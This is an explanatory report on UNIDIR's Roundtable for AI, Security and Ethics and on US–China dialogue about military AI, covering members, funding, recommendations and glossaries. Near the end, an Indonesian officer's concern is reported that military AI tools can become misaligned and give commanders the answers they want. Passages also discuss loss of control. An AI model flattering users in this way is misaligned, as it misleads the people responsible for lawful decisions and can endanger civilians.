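# UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) as a channel for US–China and cross-regional dialogue on military AI

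## What is RAISE, and who takes part?

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is an unofficial forum on artificial intelligence in security and defence. The Geneva-based United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has run it since March 2024 in partnership with Microsoft. RAISE's members work at universities, think tanks, companies, ministries and international organisations in more than a dozen countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They compare views on military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. They do not negotiate, and their conclusions do not bind governments.

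### Why states use unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks of this kind into tracks. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 brings together people who hold no government post, such as professors, retired officers and company researchers. In Track 1.5, officials take part unofficially, alongside outside experts.

Governments that distrust each other have a practical reason to let experts talk first. When an official suggests an idea, it is close to an offer, and the other side or critics at home may hold the government to it. A professor's suggestion commits nobody, so a ministry can take it up later or ignore it. Experts can also keep meeting after governments have broken off formal talks, and they can work out what each side means by a word like "control" before anyone tries to write it into a text. But because they don't speak for their governments, they can't promise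 anything, and it is hard to tell whether a conciliatory remark reflects policy or only the speaker's opinion.

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, spoke about distrust over military AI at a UNIDIR conference in March 2025. According to the summary of the argument in *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), Beijing perceives export controls as an attempt to contain China's development, and without trust between the major AI powers, each will build its systems in isolation.

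The United Nations describes UNIDIR, which hosts RAISE, as an autonomous institution within the UN framework that does independent research on disarmament and international security. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who has moderated RAISE events, told a workshop in June 2025 that it could be thought of as a think tank inside the UN system, founded in 1980 and independent of the Secretariat. She said one of its tasks was to facilitate "dialogue where there is none", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). UNIDIR has no power over states, but it can invite Russians and Americans to the same meeting without either government having to host it.

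### From Bellagio to Geneva

RAISE first met in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Most of the participants came from industry and research, joined by "select government representatives". UNIDIR's online summary of the policy brief that followed, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), does not name the representatives' countries. The brief describes the meeting's two tasks: to review how AI is already used in security and defence, and to pick the areas where guidance was most needed. Participants settled on six areas, including trust-building and data practices. They kept to the military domain because diplomacy was moving fastest there, with a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) due that autumn. The plan was to widen the scope later to national, environmental and human security.

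The second roundtable took place in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, three days before the REAIM summit opened in the same city. *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (UNIDIR, 2024) lists the three aims UNIDIR set for the meeting: to analyse current approaches to AI in defence, to apply the six Bellagio themes to real settings, and to agree on a workplan for the months ahead. UNIDIR and Microsoft then co-hosted a breakout session on the six themes at the summit.

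RAISE held a side event at UN headquarters in New York on 24 October 2024 for delegates to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. According to UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024), the speakers were Michael Karimian of Microsoft, two UNIDIR staff members, an official from the UN's disarmament office, a Dutch diplomat and an AI specialist from Kenya's defence ministry.

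From 2025, RAISE's visible activity shifted to large public conferences. The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025, drew nearly 500 participants, and UNIDIR presented it as a flagship event under RAISE. Most of the agenda followed the six Bellagio themes. Unlike the Bellagio and Seoul meetings, the conference was open to all. Ambassadors speaking in public mostly restate national positions, and they lose the deniability that makes unofficial talks useful.

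The second conference followed on 18–19 June 2026, directly after states held informal exchanges on military AI in the same city. Shen Jian spoke again, as did a Russian senior counsellor and diplomats from France, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The programme, UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), lists no speaker as holding a US government post. The American speakers came from universities and companies, including Johns Hopkins, Berkeley, IBM and Palantir. Seven RAISE members from outside UNIDIR had speaking slots. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, joined R. David Edelman of MIT and the Brookings Institution in a session on building US–China norms for AI and national security. Xiao also takes part in the separate Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

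It is unclear whether the closed roundtable has met again since Seoul. The United Nations timetable *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2025) may record another meeting. It lists a four-hour slot under RAISE's name on the morning of 27 March 2025, and the United Nations also lists a second slot in the same room the following afternoon. But both fall on the dates of the first Global Conference and may just be its room booking. The June 2025 workshop, at which three RAISE members spoke, was also part of the project, but it was open to the public.

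### The members

UNIDIR's *RAISE* page listed 26 members in September 2026. The table below groups them by where their institution or company is headquartered, which may not match their nationality.

| Place | Members |
|---|---|
| United States (5) | Kaja Ciglic and Michael Karimian (Microsoft); Kazuo Noguchi (Hitachi America, also Keio University in Japan); Robert Wilson (Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory); Nate Allen (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, also Stellenbosch University in South Africa) |
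| China (2) | Xiao Qian (Tsinghua University); Jingjie He (Chinese Academy of Social Sciences) |
| Russia (1) | Vadim Kozyulin (Diplomatic Academy) |
| Western Europe (5) | Eline Bötger (Dutch foreign ministry); in Britain, Keith Dear (Cassi AI), Ben Fawcett (Advai), Louise Marie Hurel (Royal United Services Institute) and Calum Inverarity (Open Data Institute) |
| Africa (3) | Jamal Mohamed Hassan (Kenyan defence ministry); Mark Gaffley (Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa); Kristophina Shilongo (independent researcher, Namibia) |
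| South Asia (2) | Sameer Patil (Observer Research Foundation, India); Anum Khan (Center for International Strategic Studies, Pakistan) |
| Japan and Singapore (2) | Atsushi Ikegami (Japan Defence Technology Foundation and Fujitsu); Pak Shun Ng (National University of Singapore) |
| Israel (1) | Magdalena Pacholska (University of Haifa) |
| Latin America (1) | Raúl Salgado Espinoza (Latin American Faculty of Social Sciences, Ecuador) |
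| International organisations (4) | Yasmin Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli (UNIDIR); Eric Mongelard (UN human rights office); Alexi Drew (International Committee of the Red Cross) |

Half of the 26 members work at universities, think tanks or research institutes. Six work at companies, four at international organisations and two at national ministries, and one is independent. The group covers a wide range of countries for its size, and few forums include Indian, Pakistani and Russian analysts together. But representation is uneven. Of the 22 members outside international organisations, nine work for American or British bodies and only one is from Latin America.

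The list has grown slowly, and on the public record UNIDIR has recruited no one new from an American or Chinese institution since May 2025. A version of its *RAISE* page from that month had 21 names, and the five people added since then (Gaffley, Hurel, Ikegami, Khan and Ng) work in South Africa, Britain, Japan, Pakistan and Singapore. The number of members at Chinese institutions rose from one to two only because Jingjie He moved from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to Beijing. Pacholska's move from American University in Washington to Haifa reduced the number at American institutions by one.

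### Which track is it?

Only Bötger and Hassan are listed with a post in a national ministry. One is a Dutch official and the other is Kenyan, so the list includes no serving ministry officials from the United States or China.

A few members have closer ties to government than their job titles suggest. Afina and Mannsperger write that Pak Shun Ng was at Singapore's defence ministry when he spoke at the March 2025 conference, although the RAISE list gives only his university fellowship. Nate Allen's main employer, the Africa Center, is an academic institution of the US Defense Department. Kozyulin's academy belongs to the Russian foreign ministry, and Jingjie He's academy answers to China's State Council, the country's cabinet. These ties don't make the researchers policymakers, but they do mean that "unofficial" covers varying degrees of closeness to government, and that several members probably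 have more direct access to officials than an ordinary professor has.

The list is also incomplete. UNIDIR notes that some members "have chosen not to be publicly listed". Serving officials of governments on bad terms with each other have the strongest reasons to make that choice, so they are the members most likely to be missing. The list doesn't rule out that an American or Chinese official was at Bellagio or Seoul, but it gives no sign that one was.

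With that caveat, RAISE as a whole fits Track 1.5, since it includes people from at least two ministries and some government representatives attended the first meeting. The visible US–China part is Track 2, with two Chinese scholars and a handful of people from American companies and research bodies. UNIDIR prefers the term "multistakeholder", which describes forums open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. It also says that membership implies no particular position on security questions, so the two ministry officials have the same latitude as other members.

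### Money and neutrality

UNIDIR calls RAISE "neutral, trusted and independent", a description that should be checked against its funding. Microsoft launched the forum with UNIDIR and helps fund it. South Korea, which hosted the second roundtable, also provides funding. Microsoft has two employees on the member list, more than any other organisation except UNIDIR. The company sells cloud and AI services to armed forces, including the American one, so it has a commercial stake in any rules or guidance that result from such discussions. Its role is somewhat at odds with Afina's hope, voiced at the June 2025 workshop, that RAISE would help "disrupt monopolies in the hands of the few".

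The 2024 brief offers some mixed evidence on whether Microsoft, as a partner, influenced its content. Afina and Persi Paoli call for mechanisms to monitor and enforce compliance, which a supplier would not obviously ask for. They also recommend that states recognise each other's regulations to cut compliance costs, which would suit any company that sells in many countries. Neither recommendation shows that Microsoft steered the text. Excluding industry would also have had a drawback, because private firms account for much of the research and investment in military AI.

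Which governments fund the work might matter more to China or Russia. In 2024, the UNIDIR programme that runs RAISE received its funding from Microsoft and the governments of Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All of these countries except Switzerland are American allies. Chinese and Russian diplomats have nonetheless continued to speak at the Global Conferences.

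The institute as a whole has a broader funding base, with 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR's *Funding and support* page puts their contributions at 12 million US dollars and the institute's needs for 2026 at 16.9 million. The UN's regular budget adds only a modest sum, and UNIDIR's board has discussed the uncertainty caused by cuts to this subsidy (UNIDIR, 2026). Having many donors makes the institute less dependent on any one of them, but staff must keep raising money for work that takes years to produce results.

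RAISE's 2024 brief asked for seed funding for 2024–2025 and for longer-term support after that. According to Digital Watch's summary of the June 2025 workshop, Jingjie He said that platforms like RAISE face funding difficulties and need sustained commitment from everyone involved. By April 2026, UNIDIR was asking donors to support the second Global Conference (UNIDIR, 2026).

### The Centre of Excellence and its Forum

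RAISE is now part of UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which the institute launched on 17 June 2026, the day before the second conference, to bring together all its work on AI. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Robin Geiss, the institute's director, explained that governance efforts too often run in parallel without connecting, and that the Centre would consolidate and expand UNIDIR's existing work. The Centre's work covers research, dialogue, and practical help such as training and guidance for national defence strategies. The website menu UNIDIR (2026) used in November lists RAISE under the Centre, alongside the Global Conference, a project on responsible industry behaviour and an online policy portal.

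In 2025 the Global Conference was an event under RAISE, and the RAISE page still describes it that way. The Centre's menu lists the two at the same level, which is a small demotion for RAISE, at least on paper.

Geiss has said that all five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have provided funding, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report of 20 October. The report presents this as money for the Centre, though its wording could also refer to UNIDIR as a whole. All five had already given to UNIDIR in 2025, before the Centre existed, so the statement would add little if it refers to the whole institute. If the money is for the Centre, the United States and China are both funding the body that houses RAISE. That would be a stronger sign of acceptance than anything in the member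 list, but a weaker one than sending officials to take part.

The Centre also has a Forum, which clearly overlaps with RAISE. UNIDIR invited states and others to join the Forum at a briefing it organised with Switzerland and Pakistan on the morning of the Centre's launch (UNIDIR, 2026), and scheduled the Forum's launch for 22 October 2026. UNIDIR describes the Forum as a consultative body for governments, industry, international organisations, academia and civil society, open to anyone committed to the subject. A separate advisory council supplies expert input. The Associated Press called the initiative the first international forum for key players to tackle military AI, but UNIDIR had set up RAISE for much the same purpose two and a half years earlier. Geiss was vague about what the Forum would do.

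UNIDIR's description of the Forum does not mention RAISE, so the relationship between them can only be inferred. The Forum appears larger and more open, and it routinely invites governments, whereas RAISE has a short list of individual members, some of them anonymous. The Forum could take over public consultation while RAISE returns to small closed meetings like the one in Bellagio. Or the Forum could absorb RAISE's members, and RAISE would continue in name only. The first outcome would be more useful for contact between Americans, Chinese and Russians, because people speak more freely in a closed meeting of thirty than in a forum that anyone can join.

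## What have RAISE's participants agreed on, and what did they leave open?

At Bellagio, RAISE's participants agreed on which problems to work on. As far as the public record shows, they have never agreed on a rule for military AI. The main document is the policy brief of September 2024, in which Afina and Persi Paoli set out 30 recommendations under the six priority areas from the meeting:

- Building a knowledge base: what states mean by key terms, and which risks worry them.
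- Trust building: trust among states, in the technology, and in the people who make and use it.
- The human element: what people do at each stage, from design to use in the field.
- Data practices: where training data comes from and what biases it carries.
- Life cycle management: who is responsible for a system from design and purchase through to disposal.
- Destabilization: how AI could feed arms races, proliferation and disinformation.

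A country could make progress on the human element, data practices and life cycle management by itself. For instance, Afina and Persi Paoli point out that carrying a weapon means different things in different cultures, so a targeting system trained on data from elsewhere could mistake armed civilians for fighters. Any army can test for that on its own. Progress on shared definitions, trust and stability also depends on what a country's rivals do.

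### Comparing definitions instead of choosing one

Government experts discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva struggled over terms in their early years. Afina and Persi Paoli concluded that a universal definition is unattainable and that endless argument over one can delay everything else. They cite the interim report of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose participants had noticed the same problem. Afina and Persi Paoli proposed a "living" lexicon instead, which UNIDIR would compile, publish and update. It would record how different states, agencies and legal instruments define words such as "autonomy", "automation" and "control".

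"Human control" shows why this might work. Diplomats use it alongside "meaningful human control", "human oversight" and a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, and have not agreed on the boundaries of these terms. Suppose one state uses "human control" to mean that a person approves every strike, while another means that a person chooses the area and the type of target, after which the weapon attacks on its own. Both could sign a promise to keep weapons under human control, and the second could then deploy a system that the first regards as a breach.

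Negotiating a single definition would require at least one of the two states to change its plans, whereas a lexicon would only list the two meanings side by side. Readers would see that under both meanings a person decides what the weapon may attack and where. The two states could therefore agree on that much and leave the approval of individual strikes to national policy.

A lexicon can record only what governments are willing to publish, and some keep their wording vague on purpose. It can also reveal a real disagreement without resolving it. Still, it addresses a practical problem. According to Afina and Mannsperger, Singapore's Pak Shun Ng described inconsistent terms and misunderstandings between delegations as concrete obstacles to norms at the March 2025 conference.

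The brief pairs the lexicon with a taxonomy of risks, harms and concerns, which would take account of how states rank them. UNIDIR would then use both to sort issues into those ready for international agreement, those that need more work and those best left to national governments.

### Trust, red lines and exercises

Distrust of a rival's military AI can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Afina and Persi Paoli distinguish between trust in states, in technology and in people. Good test results for a rival's software won't reassure a government that suspects the rival's intentions. To build trust among states, they recommend exchanging practices and exploring confidence-building measures. Trust in the technology depends on whether a system stays reliable in the conditions it was designed for. Trust in people extends from the commander who decides to use the system to the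 contractors who develop and check it.

They also recommend identifying "red lines", meaning uses of AI that states should rule out. These would include uses that are already unlawful and could extend to future scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). They insist on evidence so that exaggerated fears don't shape policy. That is sensible for systems already in use but hard to apply to technology that doesn't exist yet, and armed forces keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

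The brief's most practical proposal is a series of tabletop exercises, in which officers, officials, companies and civil society talk through a fictional crisis. Afina and Persi Paoli suggested that RAISE could play a central part in organising them. An exercise can show participants how the other side might interpret a drone malfunction, without anyone having to reveal real war plans.

### Shared nightmares

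Afina and Persi Paoli concede that there is no consensus on what drives AI-related destabilization, and that "stability" itself needs defining. They nonetheless think that fears many countries share, such as disinformation and the spread of military AI to malicious actors, could lead to consensus, or at least to a common understanding of "nightmare scenarios".

Rivals can discuss an outcome neither wants without first agreeing on who is to blame for an arms race. For example, an armed group with AI-guided drones could threaten both American and Chinese interests. But focusing on such outcomes suits dangers from third parties better than those the two countries pose to each other, such as a warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack.

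Technology transfer is a harder issue, and the US–China rivalry is most difficult to avoid here because Beijing objects to export controls. Afina and Persi Paoli want safeguards against proliferation that still allow equitable access to AI, but they don't say how to balance the two. They also warn that some owners could get rid of ageing systems by passing them on irresponsibly, and they recommend shared procedures for retiring them. They leave open whether norms on state behaviour should be voluntary or set out in a treaty.

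### An agenda that binds nobody

Afina and Persi Paoli write that participants chose the six areas and agreed to use them as a basis for cooperation. They do not report that participants endorsed the 30 recommendations, and a disclaimer makes the two authors solely responsible for the views in the brief. The agreement is therefore an agenda for work, worded by UNIDIR, and it does not bind any government.

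Chinese, Russian and American participants can accept an agenda more easily than a rule because an agenda requires no concessions. Agreement on an agenda is therefore weak evidence that their views have converged, since people with opposing views on human control can still support studying it.

The brief leaves the most open on relations between rival powers. It recommends drawing red lines but names none beyond what is already illegal. It endorses confidence-building measures without setting out a procedure for notifying a rival of a test or reporting an accident. It contains no measure specific to the United States and China and does not discuss nuclear weapons. This was a reasonable result for a first meeting, but in September 2026 the 2024 brief was still the only publication on UNIDIR's page for the forum.

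### What came of the recommendations

UNIDIR itself took on the lexicon and the taxonomy, but there is no sign that it has published either. It had relevant experience, having published a lexicon for outer space security in 2023. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (February 2026), Afina was still passing on requests for "targeted lexicons" across languages and sectors. The closest thing to a taxonomy is that report's list of nine risk categories, with notes on which regions worry most about each. But the list summarizes one year's discussions, while the brief promised a continuously updated tool.

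UNIDIR ran the tabletop exercises in 2025, one at each of five regional consultations that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened ahead of the 2026 REAIM summit. The consultations were not RAISE meetings, and Afina traces the exercises to a recommendation from the previous year's REAIM consultations, so they can't be counted as a result of RAISE. RAISE's influence is clearer in the accompanying discussions with companies, academics and civil society, where three of the topics (knowledge and capacity, trust, and the human element) came from RAISE's list.

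Two UNIDIR publications from autumn 2026 cover related subjects. *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* offers help with the national strategies that the brief had urged states to adopt. *From Cyberspace to AI* looks for lessons in cybersecurity diplomacy, including on confidence building. The overlap alone doesn't show that RAISE prompted either publication, and UNIDIR had already published a draft of the guidelines in 2024.

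### The industry framework

The brief also called for procurement guidelines and for translating legal duties into technical requirements that companies could follow. The closest follow-up is UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a project to write voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies. UNIDIR put it online in January 2026 and is developing it with the UN human rights office.

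UNIDIR lists RAISE as one of several foundations for the framework, alongside REAIM, the General Assembly's First Committee and the UN's principles on business and human rights. RAISE's membership suggests a closer connection. The three contributors UNIDIR names (Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation) all have staff on RAISE's member list, as does the UN human rights office. At the June 2025 workshop, Microsoft's Michael Karimian said that industry participants had used RAISE to identify what companies should contribute, including better documentation, audits and checks throughout a system's life. RAISE was probably one of the framework's main sources, but governments at the regional consultations also wanted clearer expectations of suppliers.

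All the named contributors are based in the United States or Japan, but others have chosen to remain anonymous. If Chinese and Russian companies stay out, the framework may improve conduct among American and allied suppliers but do little to build trust between rivals. Contributors do not commit to following the guidelines. In a late October commentary, *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), UNIDIR was still arguing for a shared framework, and it is unclear whether a final text exists.

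Companies may also steer rules towards their own interests, which is known as regulatory capture. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), addresses this risk in multilateral policy on military AI and suggests how states can limit it while still working with industry. UNIDIR has good reason to involve companies, since guidelines that ignore how companies build systems would be hard to apply. But buyers can enforce a voluntary code only if they write it into their contracts.

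### Where the regions differ

Afina attended all five consultations and wrote the summary. State delegations discussed their policies in plenary sessions and small groups, and companies, academics and civil society joined them for the exercise. She attributes most opinions to unnamed participants, so readers cannot tell what an American or Chinese delegate said. The United States attended the Geneva meeting while Asia-Pacific states met in Seoul, so the format was not designed for direct US–China exchange.

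| Region | Meeting in 2025 | Prominent concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, May | Under-representation of Pacific islands; lack of funding for institutions |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, June | Fast-growing demand for military AI, partly because of the war in Ukraine |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, June | AI and nuclear escalation; human control; state authority over systems |
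| Africa | Nairobi, August | Armed groups acquiring AI; shortage of local data |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, December | Preventing harm; opposition to making weapons more lethal |

All regions supported compliance with international law, work with industry, practical steps to apply principles that states had already endorsed, and confidence-building measures. Ideas for these measures included incident reports and outside observers, which are more concrete than anything in the RAISE brief, but they remained suggestions.

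Participants disagreed most deeply over the word "responsible". Some states, particularly in Latin America, argued that making weapons more lethal can't be responsible. Others thought they had a responsibility to develop military AI, given how wars are now fought, as long as they respected the law. Participants also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Several Latin American states feared that mentioning them in a REAIM document would legitimise them, while participants in other regions saw human control over nuclear weapons as one of the easier subjects to agree on, citing Presidents Biden and Xi's statement in support of it in November 2024.

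The exercise tested participants' priorities under pressure. In a fictional conflict, they had two months to buy an electronic warfare system, a swarm of stealth surveillance vehicles and software to support commanders' decisions. For each purchase, they voted for three of ten safeguards. Participants strongly supported regular legal reviews for the decision software, while control of maintenance mattered more for the electronic warfare system. The Islamabad group wanted full control of maintenance and gave independent reviews almost no votes, whereas the Geneva group was open to independent reviews and cared little about taking over maintenance. Afina treats these votes as signs of participants' priorities, not as regional positions.

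In a second part of the exercise, on the aftermath of an incident, participants proposed suspending the system, investigating the cause and communicating with neighbouring states. The consultation that the United States attended, in Geneva, skipped this part for lack of time.

### Capacity and access

Most states in the consultations expect to buy military AI from abroad. They worried that foreign systems would reflect foreign data, and that buyers in the Global South would have no effective legal remedy if a product failed after the sale. Many participants wanted to take over maintenance completely but admitted they lacked the skilled staff. They asked for training, computing capacity and technology transfer, at a time when donors are cutting aid.

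Ng had made a related complaint at the March 2025 conference, arguing that training that covers only risks leaves governments poorly equipped to make their own decisions. He thought they should also learn to judge the opportunities. But fewer restrictions on transfer would not address all of developing countries' concerns. African participants were especially worried about armed groups obtaining AI, which wider access could make more likely. Balancing safeguards and access, which the brief leaves unresolved, is therefore a problem within the Global South as well as between the United States and China.

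### Objections from Indonesia and Egypt

Two audience members raised similar concerns at RAISE's public workshop in June 2025, part of the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum in Norway. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian navy commander who researches information warfare, worried that officers don't realise their AI tools can become corrupted or misaligned, meaning they stop serving their intended purpose. He also thought such tools tend to give users the answers they want, and that a commander under pressure might accept a quick answer and forget about humanitarian law.

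Jingjie He replied that the people who decide to deploy a system often don't understand the technology. She thought armed forces would take more care once they saw that a badly designed system also endangers their own troops. Alexi Drew of the Red Cross wanted developers to build legal requirements into every stage of design, and commanders to learn how each system fails. She added that sometimes armed forces should not use a system at all. Karimian acknowledged that discussions of military AI still lack trustworthy examples of how armed forces use it, and that some of the examples come from hearsay. If so, it will be hard to draw the evidence-based red lines that the brief calls for.

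A judge from Egypt's Supreme Court asked who is responsible for reducing the risks when large companies in powerful countries control the technology. He said AI-enabled weapons were killing civilians without accountability, and developing countries had no say. All three panellists answered that everyone shares the responsibility. Karimian said companies should set clear limits on misuse and withhold support where they cannot reduce the risk. Drew said governments could make legal compliance a condition of purchase, even for systems they don't own. That would work well for a large customer, but a small country with few suppliers may have to buy on the seller's terms.

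## How does RAISE compare with other unofficial dialogues on military AI?

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It deals with relations between rival powers, which RAISE's 2024 brief barely covers. The dialogue is older and narrower than RAISE, worked in secret for longer, and has published more.

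### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Xiao Qian of CISS recalled in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the idea for the dialogue between Brookings and CISS came up in July 2019, at a security conference that Tsinghua hosts. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and she and John Allen, then president of Brookings, led the first teams. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said he had feared an arms race in which each side builds up because the other does, until they stumble into a war neither wanted. He also thought that nuclear norms had formed between the superpowers first and spread to other countries later, so two-country talks looked like the quicker route to norms.

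The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the mining executive Andrew Forrest, have funded the work. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes regular meetings in neutral countries, though the first session was in Beijing, according to CISS's *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich* (2020). The teams moved online during the pandemic. More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich in February 2026, but CISS (2026) does not name them. That is more than the 26 on RAISE's public list, although the dialogue's members come from only two national teams.

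Both teams have close ties to their governments. Colin Kahl, who leads the American side, was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the Biden administration. CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), lists two retired senior colonels on the Chinese team and mentions a few "important team members" who prefer to stay anonymous. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. There is no sign that RAISE reports to Washington and Beijing in this way.

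Meserole credited the dialogue's frankness partly to the teams publishing nothing for the first few years, and partly to dinners and conversations outside the meetings. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. These memos weakened one argument for haste. If Americans believe that Chinese planners don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe systems into service, and may cut corners themselves to keep up.

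The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each side's choices showed the other which dangers it feared most.

Insiders gave these accounts at a public event where one of the speakers was a funder. But Xiao admitted there that political tension had limited progress, and Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while China had not yet published comparable statements.

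### Two glossaries

By April 2024 the teams shared three broad understandings: AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, they should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. RAISE has not published any comparable agreement on substance.

Their work on vocabulary is more detailed. According to the interim report, CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao and Zhu call this a consensus, with differences remaining over autonomy and intelligence. Brookings says only that the teams compared their governments' definitions and did not try to write a shared one. The published glossaries fit Brookings' account better, because each side issued its own. This work is close to the lexicon that RAISE's brief proposed, but it covers only two countries. Progress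 has been slow. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

The term "autonomous weapon" shows why the work matters. The American experts use the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five features: they are lethal, they need no human involvement during the entire mission, nobody can stop them once they are active, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways people can't predict. An armed drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled by its crew is an autonomous weapon in the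 American glossary, but it falls outside China's proposed ban.

Suppose that during a standoff at sea, Chinese officials assure Washington that they have no unacceptable autonomous weapons in the area. A Chinese drone that can choose its own targets, but is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese definition, then mistakes an American patrol boat for a threat and fires. An American commander who took the assurance to mean that no weapon there could choose its own targets would conclude that a person had ordered the attack, and might retaliate for a software error. Someone who had read both glossaries would have asked whether any weapon in the area could fire without human approval.

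The two sides also define "loss of control", the term Brookings added in 2026, differently. Both definitions cover an AI system that people can no longer oversee. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes terrorists using AI to learn how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the system may be doing what its user wants, so the American definition wouldn't apply. If the two governments set up a hotline for loss-of-control incidents, they could disagree about when to use it.

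### Proposals for preventing a crisis

Members of both teams wrote a joint piece on governing military AI, built around a model by Melanie Sisson of Brookings. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-related crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, a military system acts, the action does damage, and the harmed state responds. If the response also relies on AI, it can fail too and make the crisis worse. She suggests deciding which dangers to tackle first by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready. She concedes that nobody can estimate the probabilities well and that there is no basis for trusting one method more than another.

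Kahl's reply contains the most specific proposals. He suggests that the two countries notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms, require a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He recognises that verification would be hard. An observer can't easily tell a drone with AI from one without it, and an inspection thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets.

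Sun Chenghao of CISS adds that a human "in the loop" often does little more than give formal approval, so states should be able to demonstrate that human control is real. Xiao criticises American export controls and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", though she also supports exchanges on less sensitive subjects such as AI safety. Kahl's measures, by contrast, are meant for countries that don't trust each other. If trust has to come first, notification of exercises may have to wait for better relations. Kahl's approach is better on this point, because governments most need warning of a dangerous exercise when they are suspicious of each other.

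The June 2026 report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, was written by Chinese experts alone. In it, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a deliberately narrow channel for AI incidents. Officials would use it to establish whether an anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and would leave blame for later. A short message would give the time, the affected sector, the sender's confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. Kahl had also asked for standard procedures for communicating about accidents, so a Chinese and an American member have proposed similar ideas. But Sun, in the same report, warns against rushing into substantive military talks and would rather build on the existing principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

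Recent rounds have spent more time on other dangers. The 13th, in Dubai in November 2025, focused on a framework for ranking AI risks, according to CISS's news report (2025). The 14th covered loss of control and misuse by non-state actors. These subjects matter to armed forces but are easier to discuss than either country's weapons.

### The meeting with RAISE in Geneva

Xiao, a member of both RAISE and the bilateral dialogue, presented the dialogue's work in her June 2026 session with R. David Edelman at UNIDIR's Global Conference. Edelman later told his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass, on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), that he had sensed considerable anxiety in the room about where US–China security relations were heading. Other participants wanted talks between the two powers to be part of a global discussion.

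UNIDIR gave the bilateral work a wider audience, including diplomats and researchers from countries that don't take part in it. Xiao and Edelman had already introduced the dialogue publicly at an event in New York, according to CISS. RAISE did not produce the dialogue, which began more than four years before the Bellagio meeting and has its own funders, and Edelman is not on RAISE's public member list. The clearest documented influence is that of the dialogue on RAISE, because the RAISE brief cited the dialogue's interim report when it proposed a lexicon.

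RAISE contributed to the partnership agreement that UNIDIR signed with Tsinghua University in Beijing in early July 2026. According to UNIDIR (2026), the agreement builds on Xiao's membership of RAISE. UNIDIR has also hosted Lefeng Zheng, who was on the Chinese team for the bilateral dialogue. CISS runs a separate China–Europe dialogue, which met four times in 2024 and 2025 (CISS, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Having the same people in several forums helps ideas spread, but it also makes the forums less independent of each other, so an order from Beijing for CISS to stop would weaken several channels at once.

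### Three other dialogues

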